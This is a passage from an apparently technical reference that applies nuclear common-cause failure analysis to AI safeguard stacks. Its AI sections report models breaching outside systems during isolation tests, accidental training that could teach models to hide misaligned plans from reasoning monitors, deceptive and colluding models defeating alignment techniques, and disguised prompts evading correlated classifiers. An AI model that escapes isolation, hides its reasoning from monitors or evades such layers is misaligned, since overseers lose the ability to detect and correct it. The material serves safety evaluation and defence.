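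The manual switch gets no credit for this event but might for another. If a slower fault left operators half an hour, they could reasonably rely on the switch. Preckshot would also want to know that the failure of C hadn't affected the displays they need, and that they would have time to correct their likely mistakes. Credit therefore applies only to a system's role in a particular event.

In Preckshot's analysis, if the final trip computers all fail together, no automatic shutdown works and only the manual one remains. His summary chart for a pressurised water reactor shows a trip vulnerability in nearly all of its 22 entries. The chart was made before the review resolved such weaknesses, so it doesn't describe a finished reactor, but it shows how one shared block can undermine a design with many sensors and computers.

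An applicant who discovers a weakness can correct it or document why no correction is necessary, and doesn't have to add equipment. Preckshot wants that decision to wait until the analysis is complete. An analyst who already had the cost of a fix in mind might be tempted to dismiss the failure as not credible.

### How much diversity is enough

Plant owners found the 1994 method hard to use. They could use it to find a weakness but not to work out how much diversity would fix it, and the six kinds of diversity can be combined in a very large number of ways. Owners typically concluded that human diversity was the kind they could use with the least regulatory uncertainty. However, its effect is also the hardest of the six to judge.

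The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) addresses whether a second system counts. Researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC studied aerospace, aviation, chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations outside the United States, and grouped the approaches they found into three strategies according to how different the underlying technologies are.

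| Strategy | Difference in technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fundamentally different technologies | Computer-based primary system and analogue secondary system at Sizewell B |
| B | Different approaches within one technology | Microprocessors and programmable logic chips at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland |
| C | Different architectures within one approach | Two different types of microprocessor |

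A difference in technology isn't enough under any of the three strategies, which also call for different manufacturers, design companies, functions or control logic, and signals. Under Strategy A, many other differences follow from the choice of technology. For example, an analogue circuit can hardly share a program's algorithms or operating environment. Under Strategy C, the technologies differ less, so designers have to do more work to create those differences deliberately.

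Other industries offered less guidance than one might expect. Their use of diversity ranged from none by design, with designers relying on redundancy and high-quality parts, to fairly extensive. The NRC attributes this to factors including limits on size, weight and cost, and a willingness to accept some risk.

The 2010 report also has a scoring method, which ranks and weights the differences and combines them in a worksheet so that a reviewer can compare a proposed design with the three strategies. The method makes reviews more consistent, but it applies only after an analysis like Preckshot's has shown that the system needs more diversity. The NRC also later told its reviewers that nobody had benchmarked the method, so a score should not be the only reason for accepting a design.

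Without a benchmark that matches scores to failure rates, a reviewer deciding how much credit to give can't assume that a pair of systems scoring twice as high as another will fail together half as often. A design that follows one of the strategies matches what experienced designers do, but the reviewer still can't estimate how often its systems will fail together.

### When a reviewer can set a common failure aside

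The NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19 (Revision 9, May 2024) describes how reviewers should judge these analyses. The level of detail required depends on how important the system is to safety. A reactor trip system always needs a detailed assessment, while the system that cools the control room can have a less rigorous one. A minor system may need no detailed assessment if its failure can't affect a safety function or cause a condition that operators couldn't reasonably deal with. If a minor system connects to a more important one, however, reviewers assess it by the more important system's standards.

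An applicant can remove a common-cause failure from further analysis on any of four grounds, alone or in combination.

| Ground | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Diversity within the system | Each diverse part can perform the safety function alone, and the parts share no resource or maintenance tool whose failure could defeat them all |
| Testing | The system gives correct results for every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through its logic and every change of operating mode |
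| Another method | Which causes the method addresses, how it prevents or limits them, and how the applicant will demonstrate that it works |
| Qualitative assessment | Design features, the quality of development and operating experience make failure sufficiently unlikely |

The NRC allows the qualitative route, which sounds the easiest, only for less important systems. Important systems can use the testing route, but few complex systems could pass. A device with just 30 on-off inputs has more than a billion input combinations, even before considering the order in which inputs arrive. The tested system must also accurately represent the one the plant will install.

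Regulators demand separate maintenance tools because one faulty tool could put a mistake into both systems, even if they have different designs and suppliers. Applicants must also consider systems that act when they shouldn't. The NRC gives the example of emergency cooling that starts in only one division while the display indicates success. Operators may take longer to understand and correct this than a complete failure to start.

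If a common failure remains possible, the applicant can rely on something diverse to limit its effects. This can be an existing system, a new system or an action by the operators. The applicant has to show that the backup:

- is unlikely to suffer the same common failure;
- is good enough to work in the conditions the event would create;
- can keep the plant within its limits.

Equipment that isn't safety-grade can count as the second system. The NRC asks for more proof if the equipment normally sits on standby, which is sensible because a fault in idle equipment can go unnoticed. Equipment in continuous use, such as the normal system for controlling coolant levels, gives operators regular evidence that it works.

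The applicant's remaining option is to show that the plant would stay within its limits even without a backup. The dose and containment limits are much the same as in the 1994 method. Whatever the applicant chooses, the control room must normally also have displays and manual controls that the common failure is unlikely to affect, so operators can start the most important safety functions.

### The risk-informed route

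Until recently, an applicant whose digital system could lose a safety function through a common failure had to provide a diverse backup. In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners approved letting applicants use the plant's risk model to show that the failure isn't "risk significant", in which case standard design and checking procedures are enough. Revision 9 contains guidance for reviewers on handling this option.

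In its simplest form, this calculation still assumes that the common failure happens. The applicant sets its probability to 1 in the model and compares the result with a version in which it never happens. The NRC treats the failure as not risk significant if the difference is:

- less than one in a million per year for damage to the reactor core; and
- less than one in ten million per year for a large, early release of radiation.

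Suppose a plant needs a certain safety function once every 100 years, and a common failure would disable it completely. If the remaining equipment fails to prevent core damage once in 20,000 such events, the common failure increases the core damage frequency by 0.01 × 0.00005, or one in two million per year, which is below the first threshold. If the remaining equipment fails once in 1,000 events, the increase is one in 100,000 per year, ten times the threshold.

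The result depends almost entirely on the remaining equipment. If that equipment shares a hidden weakness with the failed system, the figure of one in 20,000 is wrong and so is the conclusion. The NRC warns reviewers that some risk models leave out hardware or software components and some connections between systems. It also expects the calculation to cover operators' actions that the common failure would make harder. An applicant who uses a risk model therefore still has to investigate shared causes.

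Applicants can also use a probability below 1 for the common failure, provided that it is conservative and has a technical basis. This requires an estimate that the older method avoids. The NRC asks for evidence that defence in depth would still be adequate at the chosen value, and an assessment of how much the result depends on that value. Meeting the thresholds isn't sufficient by itself, because reviewers must also consider safety margins and defence in depth.

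If a failure is risk significant, the applicant can still propose measures other than diversity, but a larger increase in risk requires a stronger justification. If the applicant can't show that those measures are adequate, it must provide a diverse backup.

### British limits on reliability claims

British regulators make more direct use of reliability figures. ONR tells its inspectors that adding redundancy doesn't let an applicant claim ever greater reliability, because dependent failures limit the benefit. It expects the applicant to apply and justify a "common cause cut-off", the point beyond which extra copies add no credit.

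Suppose each copy of a system fails once in 100 demands and the cut-off is one in 10,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two copies gives the cut-off figure. A third copy would lower the calculated rate to one in a million, but the applicant could still claim only one in 10,000. The beta factor produces a similar floor, but the applicant sets the cut-off openly, as a limit on what anyone can reasonably claim.

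The British method gives redundancy more credit than the American one does. In the reactor-trip example, four copies of computer C get no credit once the analyst assumes a common failure. A British applicant could claim a figure for the four copies together, up to the cut-off, but would need something other than those copies to claim a better one. ONR expects applicants to consider engineering arguments as well as probabilities, so a good figure wouldn't be enough to justify a design with an obvious shared weakness.

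ONR groups the causes of dependent failure into three types. Systems can share something they need, such as a power supply or cooling water. They can share a location and so be exposed to the same leak or heat, a risk that distance and barriers reduce. They can also share inherent characteristics, such as a design, and distance and barriers don't prevent the failures that result.

Adding more copies can also create new problems. In ONR's example, adding identical pressure-relief valves makes it less likely that all of them stay shut when they should open, but more likely that one opens when it shouldn't. ONR suggests combining redundancy with diversity by using different types of valve.

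Sizewell B's target was one failure in ten million demands, typically split into one in 1,000 for the computer-based primary system and one in 10,000 for the hard-wired secondary. Under that split, the secondary can fail in at most one in 10,000 of the cases where the primary has already failed, which leaves very little room for shared failures. If 1% of the primary's failures had a cause that also disabled the secondary, both would fail about once in 100,000 demands, 100 times the target rate.

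No realistic test could rule out an overlap that small, so the argument had to rest on how little the two systems had in common. The modest claim for the computer-based system also helped. Claiming better than one in 1,000 for it could have allowed a weaker backup, but the case would then have depended more heavily on complex software.

The systems in the UK EPR, a later reactor design, had more in common than those at Sizewell B. British regulators challenged the independence of the EPR's computer-based systems, and its designers had to change them. Regulators formally raised the issue about its control and instrumentation architecture in April 2009, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The contrast between the two reactors fits the British preference for a simple hardware backup.

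### Objections to judgement and complexity

Both countries' methods depend heavily on expert judgement. An analyst decides where one block ends and another begins, whether two programs differ enough, and which failures are credible. The 2010 scoring method expresses some of these judgements as numbers, but the numbers are still based on opinions about how much each difference helps. Two competent analysts could reach different conclusions about the same pair of systems, and there is seldom enough experience of joint failures to show which analyst was right.

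Regulators don't really dispute this. They respond by making the judgement visible and limiting what depends on it. Preckshot wants analysts to state their assumptions so that others can review and correct them, and he says the section listing those assumptions proved significant in three earlier analyses. The NRC doesn't decide the matter on a diversity score alone. ONR cites international guidance that anyone who uses diversity should demonstrate that the chosen types achieve the protection claimed. These measures guard well against careless reasoning, but they can't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

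The nuclear industry objects more to the cost of a second system. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023) argues that independent and diverse systems address only some sources of common cause failure, and that they make a plant more complex, raise its running costs and divert resources from work that matters more for safety. The institute represents companies that would have to pay for these systems, but the technical point is fair. A second system needs its own maintenance, staff training and connections to the plant, and each is another opportunity for mistakes.

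The Nuclear Energy Institute would rather have applicants look directly for the causes of common failure. Applicants would identify unsafe actions that could occur in several redundant parts of a system, trace what might lead to them, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. They would then make a safety case that every credible and likely source of common failure has an adequate remedy. Diversity would be one of several possible remedies, used when an engineering analysis supports it.

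This approach could catch problems that diversity misses, such as a mistake in the requirements given to both design teams, but the analyst has to think of the cause. Preckshot recommends diversity because engineers can't predict every common-cause failure that is likely enough to matter. Assuming that similar blocks fail together protects against causes nobody has thought of, provided that the backup differs in the relevant way.

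The Nuclear Energy Institute says the US industry cut its average core damage frequency tenfold between 1992 and 2020, and offers this as evidence for setting priorities by risk. But many other things changed in those years, and an industry average doesn't show that any particular plant could safely do without a diverse backup.

The NRC accepted part of the industry's case when it allowed a risk-informed approach, but the applicant still has to show that the plant does not need a diverse backup.

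## Shared causes across an AI safeguard stack

A nuclear reviewer examining an AI safeguard stack would start with what its layers have in common. A stack might have seven layers: refusal training, an input classifier, an output classifier, a reasoning monitor, account controls, network isolation and human review. The reasoning monitor is a second model that checks the protected model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting) for signs of harmful intent.

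### What the six kinds of diversity mean for AI

For AI, signal diversity depends mostly on whether two layers read the same text. Refusal training and an input classifier both respond to the user's prompt, so disguising the prompt's purpose may get past both. An output classifier reads the answer, which is harder to disguise because it has to contain something the attacker can use. A reasoning monitor reads a third text, the model's reasoning. But these texts are less separate than pressure and neutron flux are in a reactor, because the attacker writes the prompt and can use it to influence the reasoning and the answer. Identity documents are a better second signal because no prompt can alter them.

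Software diversity means a different base model (the general model that a developer adapts for a particular job) and different training data, because a trained safeguard's behaviour comes mainly from those. Rewriting the code around a classifier changes little, and rewording its instructions may not change much more. Preckshot describes a similarly weak difference in reactors, where engineers claimed diversity for pairs of relay circuits in which one acted on receiving power and the other on losing it. This helped less than they had supposed, and in a digital system a single instruction that reverses a signal can produce the same difference. Asking one copy of a model whether a prompt is harmful and another copy whether it is safe adds similarly little diversity.

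Design diversity means solving the same problem in different ways, for example with a trained classifier and a fixed list of forbidden actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that, for the faults they cover, rule-based checks and mathematical proofs don't share a trained model's blind spots. The restriction to covered faults is a major one, because a rule can reliably stop an agent from deleting a database, but nobody can write a rule that recognises every disguised question about pathogens.

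Functional diversity means that layers stop harm in different ways, such as refusing a request, blocking an answer, suspending an account or cutting a network connection. Two classifiers that block text have the same function, even if they use different models.

Human diversity means that different people write the policy, label the training examples and set the thresholds at which each layer blocks. Preckshot suggests having different staff calibrate redundant instruments, so that one person's mistake doesn't affect all of them. The advice suits AI safeguards because thresholds are easy to get wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of one collection of harmless prompts and found that the thresholds didn't give the same rate on other harmless collections. A team that set every threshold from one collection could make the same mistake in every layer.

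Equipment diversity probably matters least. Separate servers or cloud providers protect against outages, but a classifier makes the same misjudgements on any manufacturer's chips. If the stack stops answering when a classifier stops responding, the outage is inconvenient but safe, so outages are dangerous only if the stack lets traffic through unscreened.

### Where a typical stack overlaps

The table below is this reference's own analysis and doesn't describe any particular company. It assumes one developer builds the classifiers and the monitor from its own models, labels the training examples under one usage policy, and buys identity checks from an outside supplier. Layers marked "shared" in a column have that column's cause in common. A layer marked "via alerts" acts on warnings from layers that share the cause, so it misses what they miss. A layer marked "separate" doesn't share that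 column's cause but may share others.

| Layer | Base model | Training data | Written policy | Input signal | Infrastructure | Vendor | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Shared | Shared | Shared | Prompt | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Input classifier | Shared | Shared | Shared | Prompt | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Output classifier | Shared | Shared | Shared | Answer, often with the prompt | Shared | Shared | Shared |
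| Reasoning monitor | Shared | Partly | Partly | Chain of thought | Shared | Shared | Partly |
| Account controls | Via alerts | Via alerts | Partly | Identity documents, account history | Partly | Partly | Separate |
| Network isolation | Separate | Separate | Separate | Connection requests | Partly | Shared | Separate |
| Human review | Via alerts | Via alerts | Shared | Flagged text | Partly | Partly | Partly |

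Refusal training counts as separate in the infrastructure column because it is part of the model. If a routing mistake causes prompts to bypass the classifiers, the model can still refuse.

A gap in the written policy can affect every layer except network isolation. Suppose the policy lists known dangerous pathogens but omits a new one. The model answers a question about it, the classifiers let the answer through, and a human reviewer approves it, all correctly following the policy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the general point that an error in a specification passes every check made against that specification. More training on the same policy won't fix the gap, so somebody has to question the policy itself.

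The model that the layers protect may also be a shared cause, though it doesn't fit in any column. Few of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested shared training data, but all of them worked on the same model. That model's safety behaviour depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. A prompt that changes those words may also mislead a filter that uses the model's own word probabilities, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't confirm this explanation. The difficulty of the requests, the choice of test cases or the goal they gave the attacker might have produced the same correlation.

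### Grouping the layers into blocks

Preckshot says that no block can consist of software alone, because a defect in one small routine can bring down the whole computer that runs it. Similarly, a reviewer has to treat a model and its refusals as one block, because refusal training exists only in the model's weights, alongside the knowledge that an attacker wants.

A strict reviewer might reduce the seven layers to three blocks. This grouping, like the table above, is this reference's own.

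| Block | What it contains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of text | Refusal training, both classifiers, the reasoning monitor, human review of flagged cases, and bans that follow alerts | The models share a base, training examples and a policy, and people act only on what the models flag |
| Identity checks | The account controls that decide who can sign up | They use documents and records that no prompt can change |
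| Network isolation | The barriers between the model and outside systems | They block connections whatever the model writes |

Strictly, Preckshot would draw the two classifiers as separate blocks and then assume that they fail together because they are alike, which results in the same credit.

The stack's seven layers form three blocks, but only two of those blocks protect against any one harm. Network isolation doesn't stop a user from reading a dangerous answer in a chat window, and identity checks don't stop a model from causing harm during its own training.

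That result probably gives the developer too little credit, since even a strongly correlated layer usually catches something. The developer could argue for dividing the stack into smaller blocks. Preckshot accepts that block boundaries may depend on commitments the applicant makes about how its equipment connects. The developer might, for example, commit to building the output classifier from another company's model and training it on examples that a different team labels under a separately written policy.

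The hardest case is a pair of classifiers built from different developers' models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that two AI systems can share:

- the data they learned from;
- their ancestry, such as a common base model;
- the training procedure and the vendor behind it;
- the surrounding tools and instructions;
- the method of checking, such as a trained model or a fixed rule;
- the standard they check against.

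According to the paper, changing the vendor removes the third and part of the second. The two models have probably still learned from much of the same public text, and here both judge the same prompt against the same policy. Two vendors may even have adapted the same base model. The paper's larger claim is that AI systems with this much in common fail together when they build, defend and test software. It presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly across all three jobs.

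By Preckshot's examples, different manufacturers and different software would usually be enough. But Yang found correlated misses even between judges from different vendors, so the nuclear rule of thumb looks too generous for language models. A sensible reviewer would treat the pair as two blocks against an outage or a faulty update at one vendor, but as one block against disguised prompts or a gap in the policy. Nuclear reviewers already give credit event by event in this way.

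The input and output classifiers may also not count as separate blocks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, a single model classified both prompts and answers, so it counts as one block. Two separate models are easier to justify as two blocks because the answer may reveal what the prompt concealed, though less so if an attacker can also get the guarded model to disguise its answer.

The independence of human review depends on how cases reach the reviewer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Like the automated investigators behind OpenAI's detectors, this user mainly corrects false alarms. Reviewers who also read a random sample of sessions would provide a separate check, but if they read 1% of sessions, they can expect to catch at most 1% of the monitor's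 misses. They should also form a view before seeing the monitor's verdict, because their judgment is no longer independent once they have read it.

### Isolation and outside contractors

Network isolation can fail too, although it looks like the cleanest block in the table. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 followed a failure of the isolation around an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation.

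A cleverly worded prompt cannot defeat an isolation barrier that does not process text, but a more capable model might. Greater capability could also help the model mislead a monitor, so it is a possible common cause of failure for the two layers even if they share no component, training data or staff. A reviewer who credited isolation as an independent layer for one model should reassess it for a more capable successor.

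Companies that otherwise share very little can use the same outside contractor. Models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all breached outside systems in tests run by one contractor, Irregular. Irregular told Constantin that the cases were a single issue (*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

The four companies' experience with isolation in these tests was closer to one piece of evidence than four, although a reviewer might have counted it as four because the companies compete with one another and have their own models and security staff. The cases provide little evidence about isolation that the companies run themselves, but they show why the vendor column should include the firms that test a stack as well as those that build it.

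### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

A developer might hope to get more diversity inside the model by training it in several ways. Dung and Mai examine whether that would work. They compare seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model behave as its developers intend:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate the model's answers.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** another model rates them against written principles.
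- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined results to train a stronger one.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then adjust them.
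- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They judged from the literature and their own reasoning whether each failure mode threatens each technique, for 49 combinations in all.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
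|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
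| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

Some of the judgements are straightforward. For example, collusion between AI systems doesn't threaten RLHF because people provide the ratings. Other judgements rest on analogy. Dung and Mai think debate would eventually fail against very capable systems because a human judge couldn't follow the argument, much as a gorilla couldn't judge a debate between people.

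RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai say this is because all three use a common training process and rely on judging being easier than doing. Every condition that threatens RLHF also threatens RLAIF, so on this analysis, adding RLAIF to RLHF does not protect against any failure mode that RLHF leaves open. This overlap is inconvenient because these three are also the inexpensive techniques that fit easily into how companies now train models.

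Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few failure modes with the other techniques, but developers would have to sacrifice considerable resources or capability to use either. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, and they expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They see more immediate promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode marked for both in the table.

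The case for that pair depends on debate working against models that fake good behaviour. Dung and Mai argue that debate, if it succeeds, can expose a deceptive model, and they cite formal results in which honest strategies win. But they also list collusion between the debaters as a clear failure mode. Deceptive models seem the most likely to collude, so debate might fail against the models it is meant to expose.

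The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Following the text would raise its failure modes from two to four and distinguish it less clearly from the other techniques. The discussion says representation engineering is vulnerable only to deception, but the table and an earlier passage also list dangerous generalisation. These look like slips, but they show how easily such judgements can change.

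A larger limitation is that we can't infer from a shared failure mode how often two techniques fail together. Suppose 10% of models learn to fake good behaviour, and each of two techniques fails on a fifth of those models and on no others. Each technique then fails 2% of the time, and multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.04%. If the two fail independently among the deceptive models, the true rate is 0.4%, ten times higher. If they fail on the same deceptive models, it is 2%, but Dung and Mai's table would look the same in both cases.

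They call their analysis exploratory and say neither list is exhaustive. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that work even when a model is imperfectly aligned, so the analysis mostly concerns what happens inside a single block. A developer also can't simply pick the pair of techniques with the least overlap, because nobody yet knows how well some of them combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas most of the other techniques adjust a model that already has its abilities.

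### How training can connect separate layers

A reasoning monitor is useful only if the model it monitors writes down what it is really planning. Even if the monitor comes from another company and runs on separate servers, the model's training could cause both the monitor and the model's alignment to fail together.

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can read the chain of thought and gives a low score whenever the model mentions a harmful plan, the model can score better either by abandoning such plans or by no longer writing them down. In the second case, training leaves the bad intention in place and hides the evidence that the monitor is meant to detect.

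OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally created this risk. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders for several recent OpenAI models had been able to see the models' reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (the recorded task attempts that are scored during training). OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it automatically.

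OpenAI found no clear sign of damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and results on a test of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on that test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had seen a draft of the disclosure, mostly agreed with the conclusion. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

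The reviewer still saw a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or other worrying thoughts. In his example, a model mentions such goals in one in 1,000 of the affected trajectories and gets a lower score each time. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be about 15 trajectories per million. A general test of monitoring could easily miss the resulting change, but the training run may have been large enough for the model to learn from these rare penalties.

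Even then, he thinks the monitor would probably detect an attempt by the model to do something damaging. The greater loss would be of evidence about the model's goals. A safety case that counted clean reasoning as evidence of good alignment and also counted the monitor as a further layer would rely on the same text twice.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random examples of what the grader saw would probably have revealed it. At a rate of 8%, such a sample would miss the error about once in 4,000 tries. An earlier error affected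 fewer than one in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's training samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

Keeping a model's reasoning away from graders may not be enough. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model for its final answers can also change how it reasons, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning. Redwood thinks it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning. A developer that wanted credit for its monitor would therefore need records of how it trained earlier models as well as the current one.

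Layers can also become connected when they are developed or tested using the same incidents. After its long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and used them to help improve the model's alignment. It then tested its new monitoring system by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging for known problems, but any kind of misbehaviour that nobody noticed the first time would be missing from both the evaluations and the replay, so both layers could have the same gap and still pass.

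## What tests show about AI safeguards failing together

Shared causes show where layers could fail together, but not how often they do. Two studies from 2026 measured how often AI safeguards fail together. Yang tested safeguards for AI agents on a fixed set of written cases, while Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards around chat models with software that adapts to each safeguard. In both studies, most pairs of layers missed the same cases or attacks more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

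### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang's set contains 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. A correct safeguard would block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The rule layer compares each action with 174 text patterns and uses no AI. The four judges are commercial language models that each read the action and give a verdict. Yang hid the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because some descriptions revealed the correct verdict.

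The rule layer and one judge missed the same 1.3% of the harmful actions, about as many as expected if they failed independently. Two judges missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times as many as expected if they failed independently.

Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

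The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, so together they count as ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 independent layers. The rule layer and the judge count as about 2.1. This is slightly above 2 because they had slightly fewer joint misses than independence predicts, a difference that could easily be chance.

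A safeguard can also escalate an action to a human. Escalation doesn't stop the action if no human is there to review it, so Yang reports every result twice, once assuming a human reviewer is present and once assuming none is.

| Stack | Value if independent | Escalation counts as a miss | Escalation counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.80 to 2.13 |
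| Four judges | 4 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 5 | 2.77 | 2.25 |

A developer who runs four judge models on every action gets less protection than two independent judges would provide. The figures in the last row are very uncertain because all five layers missed the same action only twice.

Like the correlation, the measure can mislead when layers have unequal miss rates. If one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses those same cases plus another 9%, the second adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.33. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result. For the pairs in the table, that minimum is never above 1.17 when escalations count as misses, so unequal miss rates don't explain the gap between the two kinds of pair.

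The good result for rules and judges doesn't prove that they fail independently. For each of the four pairs, Yang couldn't rule out that a miss by the rule layer doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the judge. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required only a correlation below 0.3, but so did a pair of judges that clearly failed together. Yang concluded that passing this test could not establish independence.

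### Why accuracy didn't predict a layer's value

Developers usually report how well a safeguard performs by itself. Yang instead counted the harmful actions each candidate layer caught after a panel of three judges had missed them. The table shows totals across the four possible panels that can be drawn from four judges, counting escalations as misses.

| Layer added to the panel | Miss rate alone | New catches over the four panels |
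|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rule layer caught four times as many of the actions that the panels had missed. The fourth judge mostly caught actions that the other three had already caught. When escalations count as catches, the rule layer's lead shrinks to 31 against 21.

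The extra cloud rules show most clearly why relying on accuracy is risky. They reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, so a reviewer using the multiplication rule would have lowered the estimated joint miss rate by a fifth. The actual joint miss rate didn't change, because the panels had already caught every additional action the new rules blocked. The blocklist, by contrast, missed six of every seven harmful actions but still caught nine that would otherwise have been missed.

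Independence is of little use if a layer misses too much. Yang's own project produced the rule layer and all three collections of cases behind these results. It had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after seeing failures on another, and the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each. On the third collection, which covers cloud systems and other areas the default rules don't target, it missed 52.9%. Even a perfectly independent layer with that miss rate would stop only about half of the harmful actions a judge had let through.

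Yang also tested the safeguards on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and when it was paired with a judge, the two layers' failures were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Failures still overlapped more between two judges, but a reviewer couldn't assume that rules and judges fail independently on new material.

The judges' miss rates also depended heavily on the version of the model. One judge missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while an older version from the same developer, tested under somewhat different conditions, missed 21. For another judge, 50 of the 112 batches of answers came from a different version than Yang had requested, and in 36 of those Yang could detect the change only from the log of each call. A developer that rents a judge from another company may therefore not know which model its safety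 case describes. The contrast between rule pairs and judge pairs changed much less across versions than the individual miss rates did.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The strongest was a guard model, a classifier that checks both prompts and answers. The others were two probes, a filter for improbable text, a check for unusual strings of characters, an instruction added to encourage refusals, and a method that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes the majority result.

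They distinguish three things that people might mean when they say that two safeguards fail together.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviours vulnerable | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests succeed | Whether an attacker who is free to change the wording can get the same help past each safeguard |
| Same inputs missed | Give every safeguard exactly the same prompts | How often they fail together on one prompt |
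| Assembled stack defeated | Attack all the safeguards together | How much protection the deployed stack gives |

Two safeguards can look alike on the first measure but different on the second. For example, an attacker might get the same dangerous answer past both by wording the request differently for each, while each safeguard might catch the wording that defeated the other. The formula for two layers requires the second measure.

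On Vicuna, the same requests often succeeded against different safeguards. The fifteen pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly attacked the model with no safeguards, the average correlation between runs was 0.62. Only five pairs exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, and the baseline varied by 0.094 between runs.

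This means the overlap could come entirely from the requests and the attack. The safeguards still don't fail independently, since a correlation near 0.62 is far from zero. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. After adjusting for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so request difficulty explained 71% of it. On Llama-2 it explained only 34%, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for a third model.

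The best fix depends on why the safeguards fail together. If two classifiers share a flaw, replacing one may help. If their failures overlap because the model readily answers certain requests, a new classifier may well struggle with the same requests, and training the model further might work better.

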